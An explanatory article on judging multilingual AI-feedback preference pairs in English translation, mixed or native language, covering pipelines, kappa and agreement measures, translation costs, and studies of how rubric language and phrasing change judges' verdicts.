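# Judging multilingual AI feedback in English translation or in the original language

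## AI feedback and the choice of judging language

AI feedback is a way of training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on another language model's judgements. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the assistant towards the kind of response the workers preferred. This method typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. With AI feedback, a language model called the judge marks the better response instead. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one.

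### From a principle to a label

The judge needs a definition of "better". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic provided one with a constitution, a written list of principles. In the first of two training stages, the assistant criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and the researchers train it on the rewritten versions.

The judge is used in the second stage. The assistant receives a provocative prompt and writes two responses. The judge then receives the conversation, one of sixteen principles chosen at random, and the two responses, labelled A and B, and completes the line "The answer is:". The researchers use the probability the judge gives each letter as the label, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. They report that these soft labels worked much better than labels of 1 and 0. They trained a preference model (many later papers call it a reward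 model) on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. This model gives each response a score, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly.

The judge can also write out its reasoning before it answers. When Bai and colleagues tried this, the judge put nearly all its probability on the option it had argued for, so they limited the labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues used this method in *mR3* (2025) with a judge they had trained on 72 languages.

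Whichever method the developer picks, the assistant learns only from the judge's labels at this stage, not from the principle itself. If the judge misreads the principle, the assistant learns the misreading, and no later training step checks the labels against the principle.

The principles are short and general. Under one of the original sixteen, the judge picks what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, drew such principles from the public by having 1,002 US adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They ranked each proposal by multiplying the estimated rate of agreement in one opinion group by the rate in the other, so a rule that either group disliked ranked low however popular it was overall. They then reworded the top proposals as instructions to a judge.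 For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting constitution has 75 principles, including "Choose the response that least invades privacy." Huang and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to reflect any public outside the United States.

Other researchers have adopted the template. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 185 rules from AI research and psychology into the same "Choose the response that" form, had a language model choose between two responses under each rule, and compared its choices with people's.

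### Three texts, each with a language

Both constitutions are in English. Suppose now that a developer wants to train the assistant on conversations in Korean or Swahili as well. A single call to the judge involves three texts: the principle with the instructions around it, the prompt with its two responses, and the reasoning that the judge writes on the way to a label. Each can be in English or in the original language of the conversation. (Most studies of multilingual judges use a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, in place of a principle. It does the same job.)

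English is the natural starting point for the principle only because these constitutions were written in English. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public in each jurisdiction draft its own constitution, and many principles would then start out in another language.

Three combinations cover most of what people do:

| Route | Principle and instructions | Prompt and responses | Judge's reasoning |
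|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot judging | English | English translation | English |
| Native judging | Original language | Original language | Original language, as a rule |
| Mixed judging | English | Original language | English, as a rule |

The last column, the language of the reasoning, is the least certain. Anugraha and colleagues vary it separately from the rubric language and compare three set-ups, all with the responses left in the original language: English rubric with English reasoning, translated rubric with English reasoning, and translated rubric with reasoning in the target language. To get reasoning in the target language, they had to force it with a system prompt and prefilled opening words in that language. A judge may therefore still reason in English when the rubric and responses are in the target language, and readers can't tell whether it did if the study doesn't report the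 reasoning language.

The case for pivot judging, in which the text is translated into English, is that models usually judge best in that language. The case for native judging is that translation can remove what the label depends on. For example, two Korean replies that differ only in the politeness of a verb ending may become the same English sentence, and then no judge can tell which is "most respectful". Mixed judging tries to get both advantages by giving the rule in English and keeping the text being judged in the original language.

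*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) studied models that were answering questions, not judging answers. The models generally reasoned better in English than in the language of the question, but translating the question into English sometimes introduced errors that they would probably have avoided in the original language.

### Placing a study in the table

Mixed judging is common, but papers seldom call it that. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested large language model (LLM) judges on 25 languages, using an English prompt template with a slot for the name of the language under evaluation. They chose English because earlier work had found that English prompts performed better. A reader could easily mistake theirs for a study of native judging. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) bases its judge prompt, also in English, on Fu and Liu's. *Towards Reliable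 Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term "partial translation" for applying an English rubric to material in the target language, and after a first comparison uses this method in all its remaining experiments. According to Anugraha and colleagues, earlier work on multilingual reward models typically used English prompts with English reasoning.

If these papers report that a judge does badly in Telugu, for example, the finding concerns a judge that applied an English rule to Telugu text. A Telugu rule might have produced better or worse results. The label "multilingual" doesn't specify the languages of the rule and the text, so each study should be classified in the table before anyone uses it as evidence for a route.

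Some studies make the placing easy. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, run all three routes under other names: "Trans-Eval" is pivot judging, "Cross-Lingual" is mixed and "Monolingual" is native. Their Trans-Eval condition covers only translation and summarisation tasks, though, so the three-way comparison is narrower than the study as a whole. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, give judges Korean dialogues with either a Korean or an English rubric, which compares native with mixed judging. In the main comparison the judge always reads the dialogue in Korean, never in English translation, so that comparison cannot settle anything about pivot judging. (Sixty of the Korean dialogues are themselves machine translations from English.)

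*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual work, separates judges that evaluate the output of a finished system from models that write labels for later analysis or training. AI feedback belongs to the second kind, but most of the evidence on judging languages comes from the first, so applying it to training is an inference. That inference seems fair when the issue is whether a given label is right, since the judge does much the same task in both settings. It is much weaker when the issue is how much harm a wrong label does. Scattered errors may partly cancel when a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, but errors that always go in the same direction in one language will not.

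### Measuring a judge

Constitutional AI relies on pairwise judging, in which the judge chooses between two responses. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and gives it a score, often from 1 to 5, or labels it "correct" or "incorrect". Fu and Liu use pointwise judging because matching sets of candidate responses in many languages are hard to obtain. Mehrabi and colleagues also use it.

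A developer can turn two scores into a preference label by choosing the response with the higher score, but scores and labels fail in different ways. If a judge scores every Swahili response exactly one point below its English version, its scores are inconsistent across languages, but its preference labels stay the same because both responses in each pair lose one point. A judge that gives nearly every response a 4 produces scores that look stable but yield hardly any labels, because most pairs tie.

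Accuracy is the share of labels that match a trusted reference, ideally the judgement of native speakers. Consistency is how often the label stays the same when only the language changes. Each case where the label changes is a flip. Consistency is much easier to measure because it requires no reference, only judging the same material in two languages and counting the flips. Han and Kim, for instance, use no human labels in their study.

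Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two people who toss coins between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here is an invented case. A judge labels 100 preference pairs twice, once in English translation and once in the original language.

| | Original: A better | Original: B better | Total |
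|---|---|---|---|
| English: A better | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| English: B better | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The labels agree in 45 + 30 = 75 cases, so observed agreement is 0.75 and there are 25 flips. The judge picks A in 60 per cent of the English cases and 55 per cent of the originals. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both would be B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so chance agreement is 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so 75 per cent agreement here is roughly halfway between the two.

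Researchers use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, for more than two sets of labels. Fu and Liu compute it by treating each language as a separate rater.

Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. If the four cells were instead 90, 5, 5 and 0, agreement would rise to 90 per cent, but chance agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa would fall slightly below zero. This affects how to read Fu and Liu's kappas, because they show their judges only reference answers, so the right verdict is always "correct". One of their judges, GPT-3.5, was right 97.67 per cent of the time on a set of reading questions but had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14. The problem is smaller for preference pairs if the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, since A and B then each win about half the time.

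A judge can give the same labels in every language and still be wrong. Suppose a developer uses the principle "Choose the response that least invades privacy" with 100 prompts that ask about a private person. In every pair, one response gives out the person's home address and the other declines, and the developer has shuffled the order so that the address comes first in 50 pairs. A judge that always prefers the more detailed response will choose the address in English, Korean and Swahili. The agreement table for any two of these languages will then have cells of 50, 0, 0 and 50, which gives a kappa of exactly 1 even though every label is wrong. Fu and Liu report accuracy alongside kappa for this reason.

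Inconsistency is more informative. Han and Kim point out that when a judge gives different verdicts on two items with the same meaning, at least one verdict must be wrong. In the invented table above, the 25 flips mean that at least 25 of the judge's 200 labels are wrong, an error rate of at least 12.5 per cent. Calculating this minimum does not require a native speaker to check the data.

That floor depends on the correct label being the same in both languages. This is surely true for the home address, but it may not be for the two Korean replies. The translation loses the polite ending, so the English versions may deserve a different label from the originals, and the judge can change its label while reading both texts correctly. In that case, only the label on the Korean text is useful for training an assistant that writes Korean.

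## Running each pipeline step by step

Suppose a user tells the assistant in Spanish that he has found a neighbour's wallet and asks how to return it to her. The assistant writes two responses. The photo response is "Publique una foto de su carné en el grupo del barrio", or "Post a photo of her identity card in the neighbourhood group." The delivery response is "Busque su dirección en el carné y llévesela a casa", or "Look up her address on the card and take it to her house." The developer needs to label one as better under the principle "Choose the response that least invades privacy." The delivery response should win, because it uses the neighbour's address once and shows it to nobody else.

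Pivot, mixed and native judging take this invented pair through the same six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the language | Prompt and both responses | A language code for each text | The codes and the detector's confidence |
| Translate | Pivot: all three texts. Native: principle and instructions, once per language. Mixed: nothing | English texts, or a Spanish principle | Translation system, version and settings; every output, including refusals |
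| Build the judge prompt | Principle, instructions and pair | Two prompts, one for each order of the responses | Full text of both prompts |
| Judge in both orders | The two prompts | Two raw outputs | Judge, version and settings; raw outputs; probabilities of A and B |
| Parse the verdict | Raw outputs | The preferred response in each order | Parsing failures by language; disagreements between orders |
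| Attach the label | The verdict and the original texts | A Spanish training pair with a label | Route, principle and a link to any translation |

The log is for tracing mistakes. If the photo response wins, the error may have come from the translator, the judge or the parser, and you can't tell which from the final label alone.

### Translating the pair into English

The developer should identify the language of each text separately, because an assistant may answer a Spanish question in English. Pivot judging would hide this mistake, since the judge sees both responses in English.

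In pivot judging, either a separate system or the judge itself then translates the text. Basu, Kolari and Yu used a separate system in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025). They wrote 500 English questions on morality, law, stereotypes and safety, translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili with the Googletrans package, and put them to five chat models. They then translated the answers back into English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each one 1, 3 or 5 against a rubric.

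Separate translations are easy to inspect. Basu and colleagues used GPT-5 and Qwen to check whether random samples had kept their meaning, and compared the grades of some non-English answers with those of their English counterparts. These checks are useful but rather weak, because two language models can miss the same error and similar grades don't prove that a translation is right. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that inaccuracies may remain. They also had GPT-5 and Qwen regrade a sample of answers. GPT-5's grades averaged 0.6 points higher than Gemini's and Qwen's averaged 0.5 points lower, so it is worth logging which judge produced each label.

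Mehrabi and colleagues prompt the judge to "mentally translate" the Swahili text, write down its English understanding, and score the text on that basis. This requires no separate translation system, but the Swahili stays in the prompt, so the score may not rest on the English alone. The judge also translates the text again in every call. If the verdict changes when the developer swaps the order of the responses, the cause could be the new order or a new translation. A separate system is better for producing training labels because it translates each text once and gives the judge the same English every time.

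The developer must also decide whether to translate the prompt and responses together or separately. The Spanish word "su" can mean "her" or "your", so a translator that receives the photo response without the prompt may well produce "Post a photo of your identity card in the neighbourhood group." In this translation the user would be publishing his own card, and a judge could reasonably prefer that to looking up a neighbour's address. The resulting label would be wrong only because the translator lacked the prompt.

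Published prompts translate either one text at a time or a whole item together, although the examples here translate out of English. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 one text at a time and tells it to keep the meaning and output only the translation. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* puts a whole item into one structured record and tells the translator to change only the text and keep the structure.

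Translating the prompt and both responses together gives the translator the context it needs and makes it more likely that the same Spanish word gets the same English word in both responses. But the translator may also carry wording from one response into the other and blur the difference the judge has to find. A sensible compromise is to translate each response with the prompt but without the other response. The number of translated texts stays the same, and the inputs get only a little longer.

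Finally, the developer can state in the judge prompt that the text is a translation. Basu and colleagues' published judge prompt doesn't mention translation, so the judge may mark down an answer for clumsy English that the translator produced. A notice might prevent this, but it might also lead the judge to guess at the original wording, which is risky under a principle about politeness or tone. Neither Basu and colleagues nor Mehrabi and colleagues compare the same translations with and without a notice, so a developer would have to try both on a small sample. For the privacy principle, an instruction to ignore awkward wording seems safe, since the label depends on who sees the card, not on how well the sentence reads.

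### From the judge prompt to a label

The judge prompt can contain a single principle, as in Bai and colleagues' method, or several. *Apertus* (2025), which presents the open language model of that name, describes a judge prompt containing a whole constitution, the eleven articles of the Swiss AI Charter. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored responses to controversial prompts and then compared the five best responses in pairs. The developers trained Apertus on the resulting scores and rankings, so this is a real training pipeline, unlike most of the set-ups in this section. But because its labels reflect all eleven articles at once, they can't show which response did better on privacy alone.

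Judges often favour a response because of its position, so the developer runs each pair in both orders. Suppose the photo response is A in the first run and the judge gives B, the delivery response, a probability of 0.70. In the second run the delivery response is A and gets 0.90. The average, 0.80, becomes the soft label for the delivery response. The developer should keep both numbers as well as the average, because an average of 0.50 could come from a judge that gave each response 0.50 in both runs or from one that gave 1.00 to whichever response came first. In the second case the scores contain no information about privacy, and the developer should discard the pair.

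When comparing languages, it also matters to convert verdicts of "A" and "B" back into the underlying answers, because otherwise a reshuffled pair could look like a language effect. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), which measures how often verdicts change with the language, does this before counting changes. It separately reports how often each judge picks the answer in first position.

A fixed verdict format makes parsing easier. *Gained in Translation* (2026), a paper on pairwise judges for multilingual reasoning, has the judge write its analysis first and end with A or B in a box. This format also suits judging in the original language, because a parser that searches for "The answer is" will miss a verdict written in Spanish. The letters A and B should therefore stay the same in every language.

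Some outputs will still contain no valid verdict. Mehrabi and colleagues record these as parsing failures and leave them out of their averages. That is reasonable in an evaluation, but in training each failure removes a pair from the data. If the parser fails on 1 per cent of Spanish outputs and 20 per cent of Swahili ones, the assistant gets less feedback in Swahili, and the remaining pairs may be the easier ones. Counting failures by language shows the problem before training starts.

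In the last step, the developer attaches the label to the original Spanish prompt and responses. The English translations stay in the log and out of the training data, because the assistant should learn which Spanish response is better, not which English one is. Each response needs an identifier that stays with it through translation and reordering, since swapping A and B would reverse the label.

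### Leaving the pair in Spanish

In mixed judging, the prompt should explain that the principle is in English and the pair is in Spanish. Mehrabi and colleagues name the language, tell the judge to apply the same criteria as it would to English, and add "Do not penalize the output for being written in a non-English language." *Gained in Translation* only notes that the responses "may be in various languages." This wording works even when the developer doesn't know the language, but it gives the judge less information.

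In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini and Llama models on five legal and two general datasets covering 15 languages in all. For some open-ended tasks, such as answering law exam questions in English and German, Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The pipeline was mixed, with instructions in English and the question, response and reference in the original language. After each run, it saved the raw outputs, processed answers, references and scores.

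Ioannou and colleagues kept the instructions in English for consistency and so that the quality of a prompt translation could not affect the scores. This removes one source of error, but a judge may still apply an English rule differently to German text than to English text. Their judge also had a reference answer to compare against, while a judge with only a privacy principle has to decide what counts as an invasion of privacy. Success on the legal tasks therefore would not guarantee good labels here.

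In native judging, the developer translates the principle ("Elija la respuesta que menos invada la privacidad") and the surrounding instructions once. A Spanish speaker checks the translation, and the judge then uses it for every Spanish pair. The developer should also run the language detector on any reasoning the judge writes out, in case it is in English.

The translated instructions should match the English ones in everything but language. In a Catalan template, Mehrabi and colleagues call the judge an expert and request one score with a short justification. In their basic English template, they call the judge an evaluator and request a score for each criterion before the overall one. If verdicts differ between the two templates, language may not be the only cause. Native speakers checked the translated prompts for only some of the languages, and Mehrabi and colleagues say that prompt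 quality may explain part of the effect they measured.

### Labelling in English and translating outward

Some developers label English data and then translate the labelled items into other languages. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* does this on a small scale to make test data. It translates the preferred and rejected responses of an English test set into French and Spanish and keeps the original preference labels.

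*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same practice on a much larger scale. HaloGuard is a classifier that screens users' prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its developers at Astroware wrote a constitution of 46 policies, generated English prompts that they labelled harmful or harmless under it, and translated a core set into 46 languages. Each translation keeps its English label. The developers chose this approach because the core English prompts had their most reliable labels. The labels apply to single prompts, not preference pairs, but a developer could treat the wallet pair the same way by judging an English version and then translating both responses into Spanish.

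The developers gave the translating model notes on each language's script and levels of formality, and had it name the tone of the English prompt before translating. They then filtered the results. They added a filter to remove refusals after a model declined in Swahili to translate a prompt and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example. Another filter removes text that repeats itself, a fault they saw in over 27 per cent of one provider's Yoruba output.

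For harmful prompts, a language model also checks that the translation keeps the request, its level of detail and its intent. The developers skip this check for harmless prompts because a softened harmless request is still harmless. But a mistranslation can also turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and that record would keep its harmless label. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba after an Amharic trial in which the checking model rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts whose translations the refusal filter and a manual review had found accurate.

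None of these filters tests the label in the target language. The intent check compares a Swahili prompt with its English source, but no judge or native speaker reads the Swahili prompt on its own and decides whether it is harmful under the constitution. The label is right only if the English label was right, the translation kept everything the label depends on, and the same verdict holds for speakers of the target language. The filters partly check the translation but not the other two conditions.

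The developers did test the finished classifier in other languages. The smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5 per cent of safe prompts in Indic languages, such as Hindi, against 22.1 per cent in English. They attribute this to having too little training data in those languages. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, and testing the classifier can't separate the two causes. Someone would have to relabel a sample of the translated prompts in the target language to find out.

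Outward translation also trains the assistant on the translator's Spanish, so the assistant gets no feedback on its own. Pivot judging uses the translation only to choose a label, which is then applied to the Spanish the assistant wrote.

### Counting the translations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs spread evenly over 10 languages other than English, and a constitution of 75 principles. Each pair has its own prompt and two responses, so pivot judging requires 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 text translations, which the developer can reuse for every principle. Native judging requires 75 × 10 = 750 principle translations, plus one translated set of instructions per language.

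| Route | Starting case | Ten times as many pairs | Twice as many principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot judging | 30,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Native judging | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Mixed judging | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of translations needed for pivot judging grows with the data, while the number for native judging grows with the constitution and the number of languages. The two methods need the same number at 250 pairs, or 25 per language, which is far less data than training requires. Outward translation can need the most. Translating 10,000 English pairs into all 10 languages takes 300,000 text translations, though it yields 100,000 labelled pairs from 10,000 judged ones.

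Pivot judging can reuse translations only if a separate system produces them. If the judge translates inside its own prompt, it repeats the work in every call. Judging each pair in both orders would then require 60,000 text translations with one principle per pair, or 4.5 million with all 75 principles. Every route uses the same number of judge calls, 20,000 with one principle per pair and 1.5 million with all 75.

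Machine-translating 30,000 short texts may cost little for a large developer, but human checking is slow. If a speaker needs five minutes per text, checking 750 principles takes 62.5 hours, or a little over six hours per language. Checking 30,000 prompts and responses at the same speed takes 2,500 hours, so in practice people would check only a sample.

Checking the translated principles is also more important than checking the translated responses. A mistranslated response spoils the labels on one pair, but a mistranslated Spanish principle can spoil the label on every Spanish pair the judge compares under it, up to 1,000 in this example, and may bias them all in the same direction.

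## Choosing the language of the principles

When the wallet pair stays in Spanish, the judge can read the privacy principle in English (mixed judging) or Spanish (native judging). Switching between the two can change labels even when the translation is good. How many labels change depends on the judge and how the principle is phrased.

### Twelve rules in Korean and English

Han and Kim designed their study to separate the language of a rule from its phrasing. They wrote four versions of each of 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation. The table shows shortened wordings of one criterion, with the average kappa between judges from different companies across all 12 criteria.

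| Structure | Shortened example | Translated dialogues: Korean / English rubric | Constructed cases: Korean / English rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.78 |
| Conditional | If the client has not declined a summary, the counsellor gives one in the final turn. | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.73 |
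| Exception | The counsellor gives a summary in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has declined one. | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.73 |

The affirmative and negated wordings mean the same thing, and so do the conditional and exception wordings. Four wordings of 12 criteria in two languages make 96 items. The instructions around each item were in the item's language, and the judge answered "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

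Six low-cost models were the judges, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, served as a reference and was left out of the statistical tests. Han and Kim gave the models 60 support dialogues that Claude had translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed cases, 12 per criterion, in which only one sentence from the client changes. They posted their analysis plan publicly 12 minutes before sending the first of 51,744 requests.

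Overall, kappa between judges from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones. The gap of 0.058 is small but statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.072). It is narrow for affirmative items and widest for negated items in the constructed cases, where kappa was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. The odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high on negated, conditional and exception items as on affirmative ones.

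Phrasing mattered at least as much as language. The judges agreed more on an affirmative rule in Korean than on the same rule phrased as a negation in English, both in the dialogues (0.75 against 0.68) and in the constructed cases (0.83 against 0.78). Developers may therefore gain more from rewriting a clumsy principle in Korean than from translating it into English.

Chance explains only part of the disagreement. When Han and Kim repeated identical requests, five of the six judges agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.85 or more. Whether two judges came from the same company made almost no difference. With Korean rubrics, two models from the same company agreed at 0.697, and two from different companies agreed at 0.687.

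Two common remedies helped but did not close the gap between Korean and English. Adding one example that satisfies each item and one that violates it raised kappa on the negated constructed cases from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English. Across all four structures, asking for a one-sentence rationale before the verdict raised kappa from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English.

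In the constructed cases, English rubrics led Korean ones by 0.132 on Korean text and by 0.198 on English text. The smaller lead on Korean text suggests that matching the rubric's language to the text may help a little, but not enough to offset the advantage of English rubrics.

### A rule applied backwards

When the criterion about the closing summary used the negated Korean wording, judges agreed on the constructed cases slightly less often than expected by chance (kappa = −0.05). With the English version, kappa was 0.58.

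In one of these cases, the counsellor's last turn does summarise the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "met" under both the affirmative and negated English items and under the affirmative Korean item. Under the negated Korean item it answered "violated" and cited the summary as its reason, so it found the right evidence but applied the rule backwards.

For this criterion, Han and Kim found 25 combinations of judge and case in which the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated wordings in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the negated Korean wording led to the opposite verdict from the other three wordings.

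The negated wording is a double negative. English builds it with "not" and "without", while the Korean item uses the negative verb 않다 twice in one sentence. If the judge misses one of the negatives, it reads a duty to summarise as a ban on summarising. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern. All 12 negated items have this double form, which limits what a developer can learn from the study. A plain prohibition such as "The counsellor does not give medical advice" might cause much less trouble.

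The drop in agreement with the Korean rubric was also uneven. It was severe for the closing summary and for recommending professional help (0.11 in Korean, 0.92 in English), and clear for three other criteria. The differences were smaller for the remaining seven, and the Korean rubric produced more agreement on four of those. Each figure is based on only 12 cases.

For training, an inverted rule is worse than a vague one, because its errors all go in the same direction. The judge will prefer the response without a summary in pair after pair, and the assistant will learn to leave summaries out. Reading the rationales for factual mistakes would not reveal this, since the facts in them are correct. (The study's judges gave verdicts on single conversations, so carrying the result over to preference pairs is an inference.)

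A stronger judge may avoid most of the problem. On the constructed cases, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated wordings 3.5 per cent of the time with Korean rubrics and never with English ones. The six cheaper models changed theirs between wordings with the same meaning in 3.8 to 24.3 per cent of the Korean comparisons. However, Opus had its reasoning switched on, and 9.5 per cent of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it ran out of output space. Han and Kim do not attribute its consistency to either its size or its reasoning.

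### More agreement, or better labels?

Han and Kim have no human labels, so they can measure which language makes judges agree more often, but not which makes them more accurate. Across the six judges, the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated wordings in 14.1 per cent of comparisons with Korean rubrics and 12.1 per cent with English ones. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever they differ, so the minimum error rates are half these figures, 7.1 and 6.1 per cent. For conditional and exception wordings, the minimums are 7.5 and 5.5 per cent. The minimums are lower for English by only one or two percentage points, and the true error rates could be much higher in both languages if the judges share a misreading.

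In 36 of the constructed cases, the right answer isn't obvious because the client only hints at the exception, for example by saying "I think I've got all that" instead of declining a summary. The item's writer intended the exception to apply, but on a literal reading it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading in 78 per cent of its verdicts with Korean rubrics and 65 per cent with English ones. The rubric's language changed how literally the judge took the client, but we would need Korean speakers' judgements to tell which language gave better verdicts.

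Claude drafted the criteria, instructions and constructed cases, translated the dialogues and compared the back-translations, and no person reviewed any of this work before the judging began. Two of the six judges are also Claude models, but they did not create the gap between Korean and English rubrics, which is wider without them (0.645 with Korean rubrics and 0.731 with English ones). Claude may still have written awkward Korean that made the rules harder for every judge. A Korean developer writing in her own language might produce clearer rules. The study also covers only one language pair and one kind of conversation, and includes no model from a Korean company.

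*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* comes closer to measuring accuracy because it compares judges' scores with reference scores, in English, Spanish and Basque. The researchers trained judges on two versions of a dataset of 100,000 scored responses. In one they translated everything, and in the other they translated the tasks and responses but left the rubrics and instructions in English. They then tested both groups of judges with both kinds of prompt.

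On RECON, a set of 500 items built in the same way as the training data, the judges did better when the test rubrics were in English, whichever version they had trained on. Judges trained and tested with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Judges trained on the fully translated data reached 0.56. The researchers conclude that translating the whole prompt is often unnecessary.

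The advantage didn't carry over to FLASK, a set of 2,000 human-scored items that differs more from the training data. Correlations were poor throughout, and no training version was clearly best. Judges trained with English rubrics gave too many extreme scores. When tested with English rubrics, their mean squared error was 4.42, compared with 2.96 for judges trained on fully translated data. Answering 3 every time on the 1-to-5 scale would give an error of at most 4, so the judges trained with English rubrics did worse than a constant score would have.

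The reference scores favour English because they come from the English originals, and the researchers kept them when they translated the items into Spanish and Basque. If translation makes a reply too blunt in Basque, a judge that lowers the score for this will appear less accurate. The comparison of rubric languages also covers only judges trained for the task, not off-the-shelf models.

A model already proficient in Basque and trained on the English data reached a correlation of 0.760 on the Basque items, while a general model trained on the Basque translation of the same data reached 0.717. If that holds elsewhere, a developer should look for a judge that reads the responses' language well before paying to translate its training material. Anugraha and colleagues also found that English worked best for instructions and rubrics, although training made their judges much more robust to translated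 ones.

### Rules and instructions in different languages

A study of coding agents seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had judges inspect the files that coding agents produced for 55 programming tasks and decide whether they met 365 requirements. The researchers translated the requirements and the judge's instructions from English into Arabic, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Six models served as judges in 4,950 runs. The agents' work never changed, so a reliable judge would have passed the same requirements in every language.

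The judges were far from reliable by this test. GPT-4o passed an average of 44.7 per cent of a task's requirements in English and 26.2 per cent in Arabic, while Gemini 3 Flash passed 35.2 per cent in English and 51.7 per cent in Arabic. Even for one judge, the shift varied with the type of requirement. Between English and Arabic, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 78 to 12 per cent on requirements about training a model but rose from 46 to 66 per cent on those about loading data, so a developer couldn't correct for the shift by adding a fixed amount to every Arabic score.

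Mahmood and colleagues describe the judge with the highest pass rate as the strongest, but a high pass rate could equally mean that the judge is lenient, and they have no human labels to settle this. The six judges didn't clearly agree more in English either. Fleiss' kappa was 0.231 in Turkish, 0.222 in English and 0.169 in Hindi, all very low. The study does show that the effect of a prompt's language varies from judge to judge, which is also the main conclusion of Mehrabi and colleagues' comparison of prompting strategies.

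To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Mahmood and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 20 of the tasks in two ways. Full localisation put everything in the target language. Partial localisation kept the requirements in that language and returned the judge's instructions to English. These are the average pass rates:

| Language | Full localisation | Partial localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 42.8% | 23.2% |
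| Arabic | 23.7% | 24.1% |

The Hindi result seems to count against English instructions, but it does not test mixed judging, in which the instructions and the rule that the judge applies are both in English. The requirements served as the rule, and they stayed in Hindi in both conditions, so partial localisation put only the instructions around them in English. The closest equivalent in AI feedback would be a Hindi principle in an English prompt template, which a developer could easily produce by translating a constitution but not the template.

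It is less certain whether the English instructions made the Hindi verdicts worse. The fully Hindi figure is close to GPT-4o's 44.7 per cent in English, which is mild evidence in its favour, although the English average covers all 55 tasks. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that Arabic was unaffected because GPT-4o was trained on more of it and so relies less on Arabic instructions. That explanation is hard to accept because GPT-4o passed so few requirements in Arabic under both conditions. It is safe to conclude that mixing languages in the rule and its instructions can roughly halve a pass rate, and that nobody can predict from the language alone when it will.

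### English rubrics and Spanish answers

The evidence so far comes from judges used for evaluation, but agreement between judges also matters when they are used for training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions five times, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time. On HealthBench, a medical test that grades answers against rubrics, the five versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Changing only the judge therefore moved the score by up to 0.043, about half the gain from training with the best judge. If English principles make judges agree more, they should also make the trained assistant depend less on which judge the developer picks.

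All the HealthBench rubrics are in English. In exploratory checks, Liu and colleagues found that English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers, and that translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. This is weak evidence, because they give no figures and say little about how they ran the checks. They still dropped the other languages from their evaluation because of it, and they cite a related effect in Japanese, where many medical criteria also needed adapting to local practice.

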